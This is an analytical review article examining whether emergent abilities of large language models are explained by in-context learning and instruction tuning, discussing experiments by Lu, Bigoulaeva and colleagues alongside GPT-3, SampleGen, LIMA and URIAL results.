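# Whether emergent abilities of language models reduce to in-context learning and instruction following

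## Emergent abilities and the claim that in-context learning explains them

Emergent abilities of large language models are abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. The models in the early studies had from about a hundred million to several hundred billion parameters. Between 2020 and 2022, several laboratories noticed that larger models often succeeded at certain tasks that smaller ones almost always failed, although nobody had trained the models specifically on those tasks.

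Some researchers took this as a sign that reasoning appears once a model is large enough. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that no such reasoning has appeared. They argue that larger models are better at picking up a task from the prompt, and that this skill, together with memory and command of language, explains their performance. The disagreement matters for safety because an ability that appears without warning could be dangerous.

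### Base models, prompts and guessing

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It continues text, and answering a question is just one way of continuing it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes the sample question "What is 556 plus 497?" A base model may continue with 1053, or with another addition question, since school worksheets often list questions without answers. Brown and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by ending the prompt with a cue for an answer. Instruction tuning addresses it by training the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, paired with their answers, after which the model tends to reply to what the user wrote.

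Zero-shot prompting means giving the task alone, as in the sum above. Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples first, as in "312 plus 205 is 517; 640 plus 181 is 821; 556 plus 497 is". GPT-3's testers typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit, and also ran a one-shot version with a single example. In-context learning means solving a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights (its parameters).

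Brown and colleagues applied the term "in-context learning" more broadly, to any prompt that contains an instruction, examples or both, while Lu and colleagues restrict it to examples. Without this restriction, every correct reply to an instruction would count as in-context learning by definition, and no experiment could be evidence against Lu and colleagues' thesis.

The random baseline is the score a model would get by guessing. It is 25% on a test with four options per question and close to zero on three-digit addition, where the model must produce the exact number. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, counts a task as solvable when a model scores significantly above that baseline. This is a low bar, since a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly on a long four-option test has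 "solved" it. Much of the literature uses the word in this weak sense.

### The 2022 definition and the evidence behind it

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Wei and colleagues infer that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. When scores are plotted against model size or training computation, they stay near the random baseline up to some threshold and then climb well above it.

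The scale at which an ability emerges varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored near chance while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better, possibly because of better training data. It is also hard to tell in advance whether an ability will emerge at any scale. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes they had suggested.

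Much of the evidence came from few-shot prompts. The survey's main examples are eight few-shot tasks, tested across five families of models. They include arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and a 57-subject exam called MMLU. Most of the remaining cases involve special techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A few-shot score depends on both how well a model can do the task and how well it can use examples. If the ability to use examples improves with size, that alone could make the score jump. Lu and colleagues investigated this possibility.

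### Three-digit addition

The most familiar example is adding two numbers below 1,000. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that accuracy in the GPT-3 results rises abruptly with model size. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Over the same range, the models' overall error in predicting text fell smoothly, along a curve that researchers could fit in advance. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than any given day. A single task is likewise a very small part of what a model predicts.

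All of these are few-shot scores. Brown and colleagues also tested the full GPT-3, a base model, with one example and with no examples. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints the model's zero-shot and few-shot arithmetic scores. Three other tasks from the GPT-3 paper make a useful comparison.

| Task (GPT-3, 175 billion parameters) | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
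| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have shifted round | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance test (guessing earns 20%) | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

Both letter puzzles fit the thesis of Lu and colleagues well. The model rarely solved them without examples, and Brown and colleagues concluded that it seemed to learn them from the prompt. But the model hardly needs examples to solve the analogies, though a defender of the thesis can attribute that success to its knowledge of vocabulary.

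Addition is harder to classify. Examples more than doubled the score, yet a base model with no examples still got a third of the sums right, over four times what the 13-billion-parameter model managed with examples. Recall of stored answers does not explain this. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 test sums in two common notations and found 17 of them. The model's mistakes also included failures to carry a 1, the kind of error that comes from calculating. So on this task, size added some ability that examples did not supply, but a single task does not settle what happens in general.

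*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews at length a separate dispute over whether the choice of metric produces the jumps in performance. A metric that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide steady improvement.

### Emergent reasoning and its rival

The first explanation, that large models have begun to reason, has no single author. Wei and colleagues did not propose it. They wrote that few compelling explanations existed and offered partial ones, suggesting that a problem that takes a certain number of successive steps may need a network with about that many layers, and that a bigger network can store more facts. Lu and colleagues describe "emergent reasoning" as the predominant theory. In their wording, models have some inherent capacity to reason, and instruction tuning allows people to communicate problems in a way that puts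 that capacity to use. They name nobody who holds the theory in that form. Bigoulaeva and colleagues come closer to naming someone who does, citing a 2023 paper by Bubeck and others for the view that language models show early signs of intelligence.

Because the opposing view is partly a reconstruction, much depends on what counts as reasoning. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It may become excellent at this and still fail at other problems that require logic, so its success would not show an emergent capacity to reason. They count an ability as emergent only if the model was never trained for it, a condition that the 2022 definition does not contain. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also distinguish reasoning from extrapolation. In their view, language models extrapolate from their training data rather than merely repeating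 it, and the data limit how far they can extrapolate. There is no agreed line between very far-reaching extrapolation and reasoning, and some of the dispute is about where to draw it.

Lu and colleagues' rival explanation combines memory, linguistic skill and in-context learning. Memory accounts for answers to factual questions, such as the capital of a country. Linguistic skill, which they accept as emergent, accounts for grammar and usage. In-context learning has to account for everything else, including tasks that look like reasoning.

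People now mostly use instruction-tuned models without giving examples, which is an obvious difficulty for the claim that in-context learning explains these models' abilities. Lu and colleagues respond with a hypothesis they call implicit in-context learning. They suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into the form that in-context learning requires, so that the same process can handle it. Asked to multiply 920,214 by 2,939, the model would behave as if several worked multiplications preceded the question. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the model literally composes such examples, and they leave the underlying mechanism to future work.

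Language models invent facts, are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and sometimes reach a correct answer through contradictory steps. Lu and colleagues argue that a system that could reason would do none of this. Their argument is persuasive against flawless reasoning but much less so against fallible reasoning, because people who can reason also misremember, misread badly worded questions and reach right answers by accident. They also argue that their theory is simple because it relies on in-context learning, which is already well established, and introduces nothing new. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that how base models generalise from examples is still an open question, so the theory is less simple than it looks.

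### Four claims in one

What goes by the name of the in-context learning explanation contains four claims:

- The evaluation claim: without examples in the prompt and without instruction tuning, models show almost no emergent abilities. Lu and colleagues base this on tests of four model families over 22 tasks.
- The mechanism claim: instruction-tuned models succeed through implicit in-context learning, not through reasoning that emerged with size.
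- The predictability claim: in-context learning improves foreseeably with scale, so it is not itself an emergent ability, and what rests on it should not take anyone by surprise.
- The safety claim: since no reasoning emerges, language models hold no latent hazardous abilities, meaning dangerous things that a model can do but does not show under ordinary testing.

Lu and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3 generation. They could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released its base version, but they expected their findings to hold for it. They also thought further increases in size alone were unlikely to produce reasoning. Berti and colleagues think the performance of later systems, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, makes it doubtful that the findings are still relevant.

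Though the four claims appear together as one argument, each of them can be true while the next is false.

Suppose the evaluation claim is right and base models do fail without examples. A base model given a bare question may fail because it cannot do the task, or because nothing in the prompt makes an answer the most likely continuation. In the second case, instruction tuning could be giving access to a capacity the model already had, which is roughly what the emergent-reasoning theory holds. Tuning could also teach skills the base model never had. Either way, the mechanism claim would be wrong even though the test results were valid.

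Even if in-context learning explains emergent abilities, those abilities may still be unpredictable. Critics have objected that if in-context learning itself appears only above a certain model size, its own emergence still needs explaining. The GPT-3 results show both gradual and sudden improvement. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, the few-shot score rose with model size, and rose faster than the zero-shot score, which looks like steady improvement in the use of examples. But the few-shot score on three-digit addition rose sharply between the last two models in the series. From the average alone, a developer could have predicted that the next model would use examples better, but not that it would be able to add three-digit numbers.

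Predictability and the absence of reasoning are not enough to support the safety claim. Whoever writes the prompt supplies the examples and instructions, so if a model performs a harmful task only with the right prompt, anyone who finds that prompt can still get the model to do it.

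## Tests that remove examples and instruction tuning

Solved examples and instruction tuning can both raise a model's score. To find out what model size contributes without that help, Lu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without it. They released the results as a preprint in 2023 and published them, after peer review, at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their results are the main evidence for the evaluation claim.

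Lu and colleagues have reason to distrust examples. If a prompt contains several film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, a large model can mislabel the next review in the same way. They conclude that examples steer a model, and that a few-shot score measures what a model can do after being shown what to do but is weak evidence of what it can do unaided.

Instruction tuning raises a different problem, because a tuned model has already been trained on many tasks, some of which may resemble the test. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, a position paper that shares an author with the 2024 study, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) describe a model trained to answer questions about social situations at work. If the model then answers questions about social situations at home, they would call this generalisation over a narrow range rather than the emergence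 of reasoning.

### The four conditions

Testing a base model and an instruction-tuned one, each with and without examples in the prompt, gives four conditions.

| | No examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | No help of either kind. Scores stay near guessing on almost every task. | In-context learning in the strict sense. Large models do well on tasks that small ones fail. |
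| **Instruction-tuned model** | The way most people use these models. Large models solve many tasks, and the dispute is about why. | Both kinds of help together. Large models again do well on tasks that small ones fail. |

Lu and colleagues tested 18 models on 22 tasks in over 1,000 experiments. The models came from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and had between 60 million and 175 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models included OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they describe as the model behind ChatGPT without the ability to chat. They chose it over ChatGPT because it gives direct answers that are easier to score.

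"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" treats the base model without examples as the most important test condition. It argues that instruction-tuned models and few-shot prompts are both poor guides to what a model is inherently capable of. If reasoning appears with size, it should be visible in a large base model that receives only the question.

Models answer in free text, so the scoring method matters too. Lu and colleagues used BERTScore accuracy, which measures how similar the model's text is to each possible answer, so a correct answer in unexpected words still counts. Bigoulaeva and colleagues later used the same method for most tasks.

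### Two tasks out of fourteen

Earlier work had called 14 of the tasks emergent. When Lu and colleagues gave base models the question alone, only two of them still showed the emergent pattern. Berti and colleagues, summarizing the study, write that the models did only marginally better than guessing on the others.

The two exceptions are Hindu Knowledge, a quiz on Hindu mythology, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests whether a model can identify the grammatical role of made-up words. Lu and colleagues attribute the quiz results to memory and the grammar results to command of language. Both exceptions fit their theory, under which a base model can have these abilities without being given examples.

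The count of two out of 14 is uncertain because it depends on which tasks are classified as emergent. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models, by how scores changed with model size. They list Hindu Knowledge as emergent but put the nonsense-word test among the tasks on which scores rose smoothly. Two of the researchers assigned these labels by hand, and they had to use judgement because "near-random" has no fixed definition. The labels also depend on the models tested. Bigoulaeva and colleagues label a test of causal judgement as not emergent based on GPT models, while Wei and colleagues list it as emergent in PaLM. However the tasks are classified, base models without examples did poorly on nearly all of them.

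### A puzzle about five books

Bonial and colleagues illustrate the result with a logical-deduction puzzle from BIG-Bench. Five books stand on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the gray one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the gray, and the purple is second from the right. The model must name the leftmost book. The order from left to right is black, blue, gray, purple, red, so the answer is black.

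A base model given only a puzzle and five possible answers may continue with another puzzle instead of an answer. If the prompt first shows other solved puzzles, the most likely continuation is an answer in the same form. An instruction-tuned model receives the puzzle alone in one condition and after solved puzzles in the other.

According to Bonial and colleagues, base models solve such puzzles only with examples, while tuned models need none. Bigoulaeva and colleagues give figures for three of the four conditions; they did not run the tuned model with examples. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 and did their own instruction tuning. Three of their other tasks help interpret the puzzle scores.

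| Task (Llama-2, 13 billion parameters) | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering puzzles like the five books | 20% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| School maths problems with four options | 25% | 0.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% |
| Choosing the right ending for a short story | 50% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 33% | 33.9% | 37.0% | 80.7% |

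The puzzle scores move in the direction that Bonial and colleagues describe, but "solve" overstates the result, because the model got more than seven puzzles in ten wrong even with examples. It could have reached that score without working out any order. In the puzzle about the books, the text describes only the black and the blue book as being to the left of another, so a model that picked one of those two at random would be right half the time. This task therefore gives little support to the idea that examples or tuning release an ability to reason, or to the idea that examples teach a model to solve the puzzles.

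The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 gained much less from examples than the larger version did, scoring 19.0% without them and 22.3% with them. This fits the view that larger models make better use of examples, though it is only one comparison on one task.

### Why a base model may fail a bare question

The maths problems show that a low score can be misleading. Without examples, base Llama-2 got 0.7% right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it can hardly have been choosing among the options. The same model got 58.2% when the prompt contained examples. The prompt without examples probably seldom led it to state an answer, since a few solved problems are unlikely to have taught it school mathematics.

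The format of the prompt makes this likely. The plain version that Bigoulaeva and colleagues list consists of the word "Question", the question, the word "Options" and the options. It lacks the cue for an answer that Brown and colleagues put at the end of GPT-3's addition problems. The story task also suggests this. Continuing a story is close to what a base model does in training, yet Llama-2 chose between two endings no better than chance on a plain prompt, while with examples it was right four times in five.

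The base models scored near zero on the maths problems but close to chance on the ordering puzzles. If base models often fail to answer, the difference may come from the scoring. Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored the maths problems by exact match, so a reply with no answer in it scored zero. They scored the puzzles with BERTScore accuracy, which picks the option most similar to whatever the model wrote. Even irrelevant text will be closest to some option, and that option will be correct about as often as a guess would be. A model that attempts every puzzle and fails can therefore get the same score as a model that never answers. Lu and colleagues also used this scoring method, so a result near the random baseline in their study could reflect either behaviour.

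Bigoulaeva and colleagues met the same difficulty with a tuned model. After they instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, it scored 1.9% on the maths problems, while the base version had scored 62.3% with examples. The replies they print suggest why the tuned model scored so low. Asked for the average age of two people, it picked the correct option, 48, but then added a string of meaningless sums. In another reply, it printed both options, with a tick beside one and a cross beside the other. The researchers treated these results as a failure of measurement and left them out of part of their analysis. The same caution seems appropriate when a base model scores badly on a question given without examples.

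Developmental psychologists have long debated a similar problem with children, who may have an ability but fail a test of it because of the test's other demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for this effect in language models. On analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgements, models scored lower when the test method demanded more of them, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

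This finding confirms that a low score may reflect the test rather than a lack of ability. But if demanding tests lower the scores of small models most, they should affect the largest base models least, and Lu and colleagues found almost no emergent abilities in those models either. A defender of their thesis could argue that a model with 175 billion parameters would have shown some sign of reasoning if it were capable of any.

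The strength of this defence depends on whether larger models cope better with a bare prompt in particular, and they may not. A larger model is better at predicting text, but if questions are usually followed by more questions, better prediction will produce another question, and the model will be no more likely to answer.

Lu and colleagues could draw a stronger argument from their own exceptions. Large base models did well on the Hindu mythology quiz with a bare prompt, so such a prompt does not always keep base models from answering. The quiz may be a special case, though, because the name of a god is a likely continuation of a passage about that god, and a model can produce it without treating the passage as a question. A question about which of five imaginary books is leftmost has no similar cue. The model has to work out the order, and a bare prompt does little to start that process.

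One way around the problem is to measure the probability the model assigns to each option instead of using its written answer. Wei and colleagues did this for LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks, using few-shot prompts. The smaller models' accuracy was near random, but the error in their answer probabilities, a finer measure, was already falling as model size increased.

The larger models had become less extreme in their probabilities, which improved the figures for correct and incorrect options alike, so the improvement did not show that the ability was growing before accuracy rose. The figures for correct and incorrect options separated at about the model size at which accuracy rose. On those tasks, the smaller models apparently scored near random because they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The same analysis of large base models given bare questions would test the evaluation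 claim better than their written answers do. If a model gave the black book the highest probability but then wrote another puzzle, the probabilities would show an ability that the written answer did not.

### What examples contribute

Examples in a prompt serve different purposes in different tasks, and an experiment that only removes them cannot separate those purposes. Bonial and colleagues gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The model answered 12, following the pattern that each sum is one too large. The examples define the task here, so without them the sensible answer is 11, and giving that answer would not show that the model lacked an ability.

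The puzzle about the books is different because its text contains the whole problem. Solved puzzles about other objects show the model that it should give an answer, and in what form, but they contain nothing about the order of these five books. A model that really solved the puzzle after seeing those examples would have done the deduction itself.

Bonial and colleagues would dispute this conclusion. They argue that whoever writes the examples does the harder part by pointing out the pattern they share, while the model needs only a basic grasp of that pattern to apply it to the next case. This describes the altered sums well but the puzzles less well, since a model that knows what the solved puzzles have in common still has to work out the new one.

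Wei and colleagues applied their definition of emergence to few-shot scores, and the BIG-Bench results they chart among their main cases used two solved examples per prompt. Lu and colleagues removed the examples, so they were not testing the abilities that the survey described. Failure without examples therefore does not refute the survey's results.

The results usefully correct a common reading of the survey, in which an "emergent ability" is something a large model can do whenever asked. A reader who knows only that GPT-3 can unscramble words will probably not guess how much of its score depends on worked examples in the prompt.

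These results fit Wei and colleagues' second category of emergence, which covers techniques that bring no benefit until a model is large enough. If large base models succeed at a task only with examples, and small ones fail even with examples, then using examples is itself emergent for that task. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' view that in-context learning is not an emergent ability, but not with their account of where the scores come from.

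### The authors' reply

The main objection to the study is that examples and tuning may reveal an ability the model already had. Lu and colleagues reply that a model trained on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), for example, may still fail at other problems that require logic.

Results from Bigoulaeva and colleagues closely match this example. They tuned Llama-2 on data that included two large collections of inference questions. The tuned model got 80.7% right on one of these tasks, while the base model with examples got 37.0%, barely above guessing. The tuned model got 26.6% on the ordering puzzles, which were not in the tuning data. On the inference task, tuning seems to have taught the model something, or at least brought out something that examples could not.

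The reply succeeds against anyone who infers from a model's success after training that it had a hidden ability to reason. But the objection to the study is to inferring that a model lacks an ability because it fails on a bare question. The natural language inference example doesn't answer that objection, because it is about how to interpret success.

Llama-2 solved over half of the maths problems with examples and almost none without them. Examples do not change a model's weights, so the network already had everything it needed for the calculation apart from what the examples themselves provided.

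Bonial and colleagues argue that base models fail reasoning tasks because they need examples to direct them to relevant patterns they already learned in training. A critic who thinks base models have abilities that a bare prompt does not bring out could agree with most of this. The remaining disagreement is about whether those patterns amount to reasoning. Bonial and colleagues say they do not, because they think models cannot apply what they know to new kinds of problem. Removing examples from prompts does not test this claim about how far models generalise.

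### How far the results reach

Lu and colleagues provide good evidence that, for the 18 models and the prompts they used, base models given no examples show almost none of the abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent. This counts against the expectation that a base model of GPT-3's size will display reasoning when given only a problem. It is also a good reason to report few-shot and zero-shot scores separately, since a single score doesn't show how much performance depends on the prompt.

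Results can vary with the prompt. GPT-3, a large base model, got a third of three-digit additions right when given no examples but a cue for an answer. A claim about what base models do without examples therefore has to specify the prompt's wording. Results may also differ for other models, and later critics have called the models in this study out of date.

The results cannot show that base models are unable to reason, because a bare question does not ensure that the model attempts the task. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may continue the question without trying to answer it. The evidence for an inability is strongest when a model fails in several formats, with and without examples, and gives the correct option no higher probability than the others.

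The four conditions also can't show why instruction-tuned models succeed without examples, because the emergent-reasoning theory and the hypothesis of implicit in-context learning predict the same results. Under both, base models should fail without examples and do better with them, while tuned models should do well either way. To choose between the two explanations, Lu and colleagues checked whether a tuned T5 model without examples solves the same tasks as a base GPT model with them.

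## Comparing instruction-tuned models with base models given examples

According to the mechanism claim, instruction-tuned models without examples rely on the same process as base models given examples. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing behaviour, since models that work in the same way should succeed and fail at the same tasks.

### From an instruction to implicit examples

Lu and colleagues contrast implicit in-context learning with the "explicit" kind, in which the user puts examples in the prompt. In their multiplication illustration, a large tuned model treats the question "What is 920214*2939?" as if it were the last line of a prompt like this:

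- 120012 * 5893939 = 707343407268
- 42092 * 2192339 = 92279933188
- 920214 * 2939 =

The instruction-tuned model then completes the last line, as a base model would after reading the lines above it. Lu and colleagues call this description naive and simplistic, and they do not mean it literally.

The imagined examples would specify which operation to perform and how to format the answer. They would not contain the answer, 2,704,508,946, so the ability to multiply has to come from the model's weights. Lu and colleagues assume this ability when they say that the last line would be relatively straightforward for a very large model. Someone who believes in emergent reasoning could accept their account of how the model identifies the task and say that the reasoning happens in the last step.

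The hypothesis would also explain some familiar failures. If a prompt is too vague to convert into examples, the model produces the most likely text instead and may invent facts. If a small change in wording spoils the conversion, the answer changes too. But Lu and colleagues have no separate measure of how well the conversion worked, so they can attribute any failure to a bad conversion after the fact.

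In a looser version of the idea from Bonial and colleagues, an instruction sets up an "implicit context" that points the model to the relevant training priors. These priors are regularities the model learned in training and can apply to a new prompt.

### The overlap test

Lu and colleagues compared a base GPT model with Flan-T5, Google's instruction-tuned version of T5. They again required only a score above the random baseline to count a task as solved.

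Lu and colleagues argued that an instruction-tuned model and a base model given examples should solve largely the same tasks if both relied on in-context learning, but would be unlikely to if reasoning had emerged in each. They found a large overlap, which Bonial and colleagues cite as a sign of a common mechanism.

It is unclear why emergent reasoning should predict a small overlap, since two students who can both reason will usually get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong.

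Suppose there are 22 tasks and each of two models solves 11. If each model's successes fell at random, they would have 11 × 11 ÷ 22 = 5.5 tasks in common on average. But two models that both solve the easiest tasks first would have all 11 in common, whether both reason, both use implicit examples, or each does something different. An overlap of 11 is therefore not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, even though it is twice the average expected by chance.

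A large overlap therefore rules out the idea that the models' successes are unrelated, but neither theory implies that they are. The overlap could come from a shared mechanism, but also from some tasks being easier for both models or from similar pretraining data. T5 and GPT both learned from large amounts of web text, so problems that are common on the web should be easier for both.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that language models can answer college-level science questions and still fail tasks that seven- and ten-year-olds find easy, which is a reason to doubt that difficulty is the same for every kind of reasoner. If tasks have the same order of difficulty for two models but a different order for people, the models probably share something that people lack. It could equally be a mechanism or the training text.

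A task for which the theories predict different results would be more informative. For example, a tuned model given only an instruction might succeed at a task that its base model cannot do even with examples. That would be hard to explain if tuning only gave the model another way to start in-context learning.

### Ninety tuned models

Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared base models with versions they had tuned themselves, so they knew which tasks each version had been tuned on. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The main tuning data came from 37 of the 62 tasks in FLAN, a Google collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. They trained each of the main models once on 20,000 items.

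They tested five settings:

| Setting | Model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | Base model | The task alone, as a control |
| Base with real examples | Base model | The task after examples from its own training set |
| Ordinary tuned | Model tuned to answer instructions | The task alone |
| SampleGen, direct | Model tuned to write two examples of the task and then answer | The task alone |
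| Base with SampleGen's examples | Base model | The task after examples that SampleGen wrote |

The 21 test tasks ranged from translation to reading comprehension. Six of them fell outside the categories in the tuning data, and earlier work had called three of those six emergent.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the tasks are ordered by score. It is 1 if the tasks fall in the same order for both models and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They report a statistically significant correlation between the scores of the tuned models and those of the base models given examples, across both model families and both sizes of Llama-2. The published averages for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 give a correlation of about 0.68.

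Part of this correlation can come from the scoring. Guessing scores 50% on a task with two options and 14% on a task with seven, so even models that only guess will tend to score higher on the first. The base model without examples fails most of the tasks, yet its scores correlate with the tuned model's at about 0.46. Subtracting the guessing score on the 15 tasks with fixed answer options lowers that correlation to about 0.28. The correlation for the base model with examples stays at about 0.67 after the same subtraction, so guessing does not explain it.

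A rank correlation ignores how high the scores are. If tuning added 20 points to every task, the correlation would be perfect, even though the tuned model would be far better. The correlation alone therefore can't establish that instruction tuning does not significantly alter what models can do, although Bonial and colleagues cite it as an indication of this.

The scores on the six tasks from outside the tuning categories are better evidence. On all six, the base Llama-2 with examples did slightly better than the tuned model. On questions about everyday social situations, for example, the base model scored 63.7% and the tuned model 61.1%. Both were at chance when tracking seven objects that repeatedly changed hands. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models cannot solve any task that base models cannot solve with examples, and the data from these six tasks support that conclusion.

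### A model that writes its own examples

SampleGen is the closest to a direct implementation of the implicit in-context learning hypothesis. Given an instruction, it writes two examples of the task and then answers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also gave these examples to the base model to test whether they helped.

| Task (Llama-2, 13 billion parameters) | Base, no examples | Base, SampleGen's examples | Base, real examples | SampleGen's own answers |
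|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.7% | 52.0% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| Questions about social situations | 36.9% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Choosing the right ending for a short story | 50.8% | 63.2% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Ordering puzzles like the five books | 18.9% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 33.9% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 87.3% |

On the maths problems, SampleGen's examples worked almost as well as real ones, even though its tuning data contained no tasks of that kind. A tuned model can evidently turn an unfamiliar instruction into usable examples, which makes the conversion that Lu and colleagues imagine more plausible. But SampleGen was trained to write examples and ordinary tuned models are not, so its success doesn't show that they do anything similar internally.

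Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that SampleGen's answers may not depend on the examples it writes, and the last row of the table suggests that they sometimes don't. SampleGen judged 87.3% of the sentence pairs correctly, while a base model given SampleGen's examples was barely better than guessing. In separate experiments on inference tasks, SampleGen's answers correlated at 0.78 with those of the ordinary tuned models. Their correlation with the answers of base models given SampleGen's examples was only 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

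### Harder prompts, Gaelic and neutral labels

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also checked whether worse prompts affect base and tuned models similarly. They reasoned that if the tuned models did not deteriorate as the base models did, the two might work differently.

The researchers had ChatGPT reword the prompt for the social questions six times, making it more convoluted each time. The last version begins "For your profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny". Both models ended up with lower scores, which the researchers take as support for their view. But the first rewording lowered the score of the base model with examples from 63.7% to 52.3%, while the tuned model gained a point. After the sixth, the base model scored 48.0% and the tuned model 52.8%. Tuning seems to have made the model less dependent on familiar wording, at least on this one task.

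In Scottish Gaelic, a language with little text for models to learn from, scores in every setting fell to about 33%, the same as guessing. The researchers expected this, but it is weak evidence about mechanism, because any two methods get similar scores when both fail completely.

In another control, Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced meaningful labels with neutral ones, such as "Input 1" for "Premise". They report that this made both base and tuned models worse, which they attribute to the models' reliance on pretraining. Their detailed scores, from a single tuning run, are more mixed. With neutral labels, the base model with real examples did worse on 12 of 19 tasks. SampleGen, the only tuned model in that comparison, did worse on 11 and better on 8, and its score for choosing story endings rose from 76.3% to 88.6%.

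The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not check whether the test tasks appeared in the pretraining data of Llama-2 and Mistral. Such contamination could strengthen the correlation, because a base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining. If that data included a task's answers, the task would be easy for both models, whatever mechanism either used.

### Where tuning does more than examples

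Another experiment by Bigoulaeva and colleagues bears more directly on the mechanism claim. They tuned Llama-2 on different selections of tasks and tested it on two kinds of inference: judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | Does the sentence answer the question? (guessing earns 50%) | Does one sentence follow from the other? (guessing earns 33%) |
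|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples of the tested task | 51.5% | 41.5% |
| Tuned only on writing tasks, such as translation | 54.3% | 37.6% |
| Tuned also on language understanding, but not inference | 66.3% | 51.2% |
| Tuned also on the other inference task | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tuned also on the tested task itself | 74.4% | 64.8% |

The model did better the closer the tuning tasks were to the test. Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that this trend is not statistically significant and suggest that they tested too few tasks. They see the trend as a sign that the tuning data shape what a tuned model can do.

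The third row is hard to reconcile with the mechanism claim. The tuned models in that row had no inference tasks in their tuning data and no inference examples in the prompt, yet they beat the base model given examples by about 15 points on one test and 10 on the other. On the question test, the base model scored near chance even with examples. The tuned models therefore gained something from training on other tasks that the base model did not gain from examples of the tested task.

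A supporter of implicit in-context learning could reply that the comparison is unequal, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues themselves stress, because the base model saw a few examples and the tuned models saw thousands of training items. More or better examples might close the gap. Practice on other language tasks might also have improved the tuned models' in-context learning. But if tuning can improve in-context learning for a task the model never practised, a tuned model may be able to do things that no base model can do with examples, and the base model's limits would then be a poor guide to the tuned model's limits.

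### How little tuning it takes

Other researchers have studied how much tuning a base model needs before it follows instructions. If it needs very little, the model probably learned little from the tuning and already had most of the ability.

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues tuned a model on about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions and answers and got strong results. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), and that tuning teaches the model which format to use with people.

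Lin and colleagues (2024) went further with URIAL, a method that involves no tuning. They put a set of rules and three example answers in a base model's prompt, and on their own test the model followed instructions about as well as tuned models. They also found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good answer anyway.

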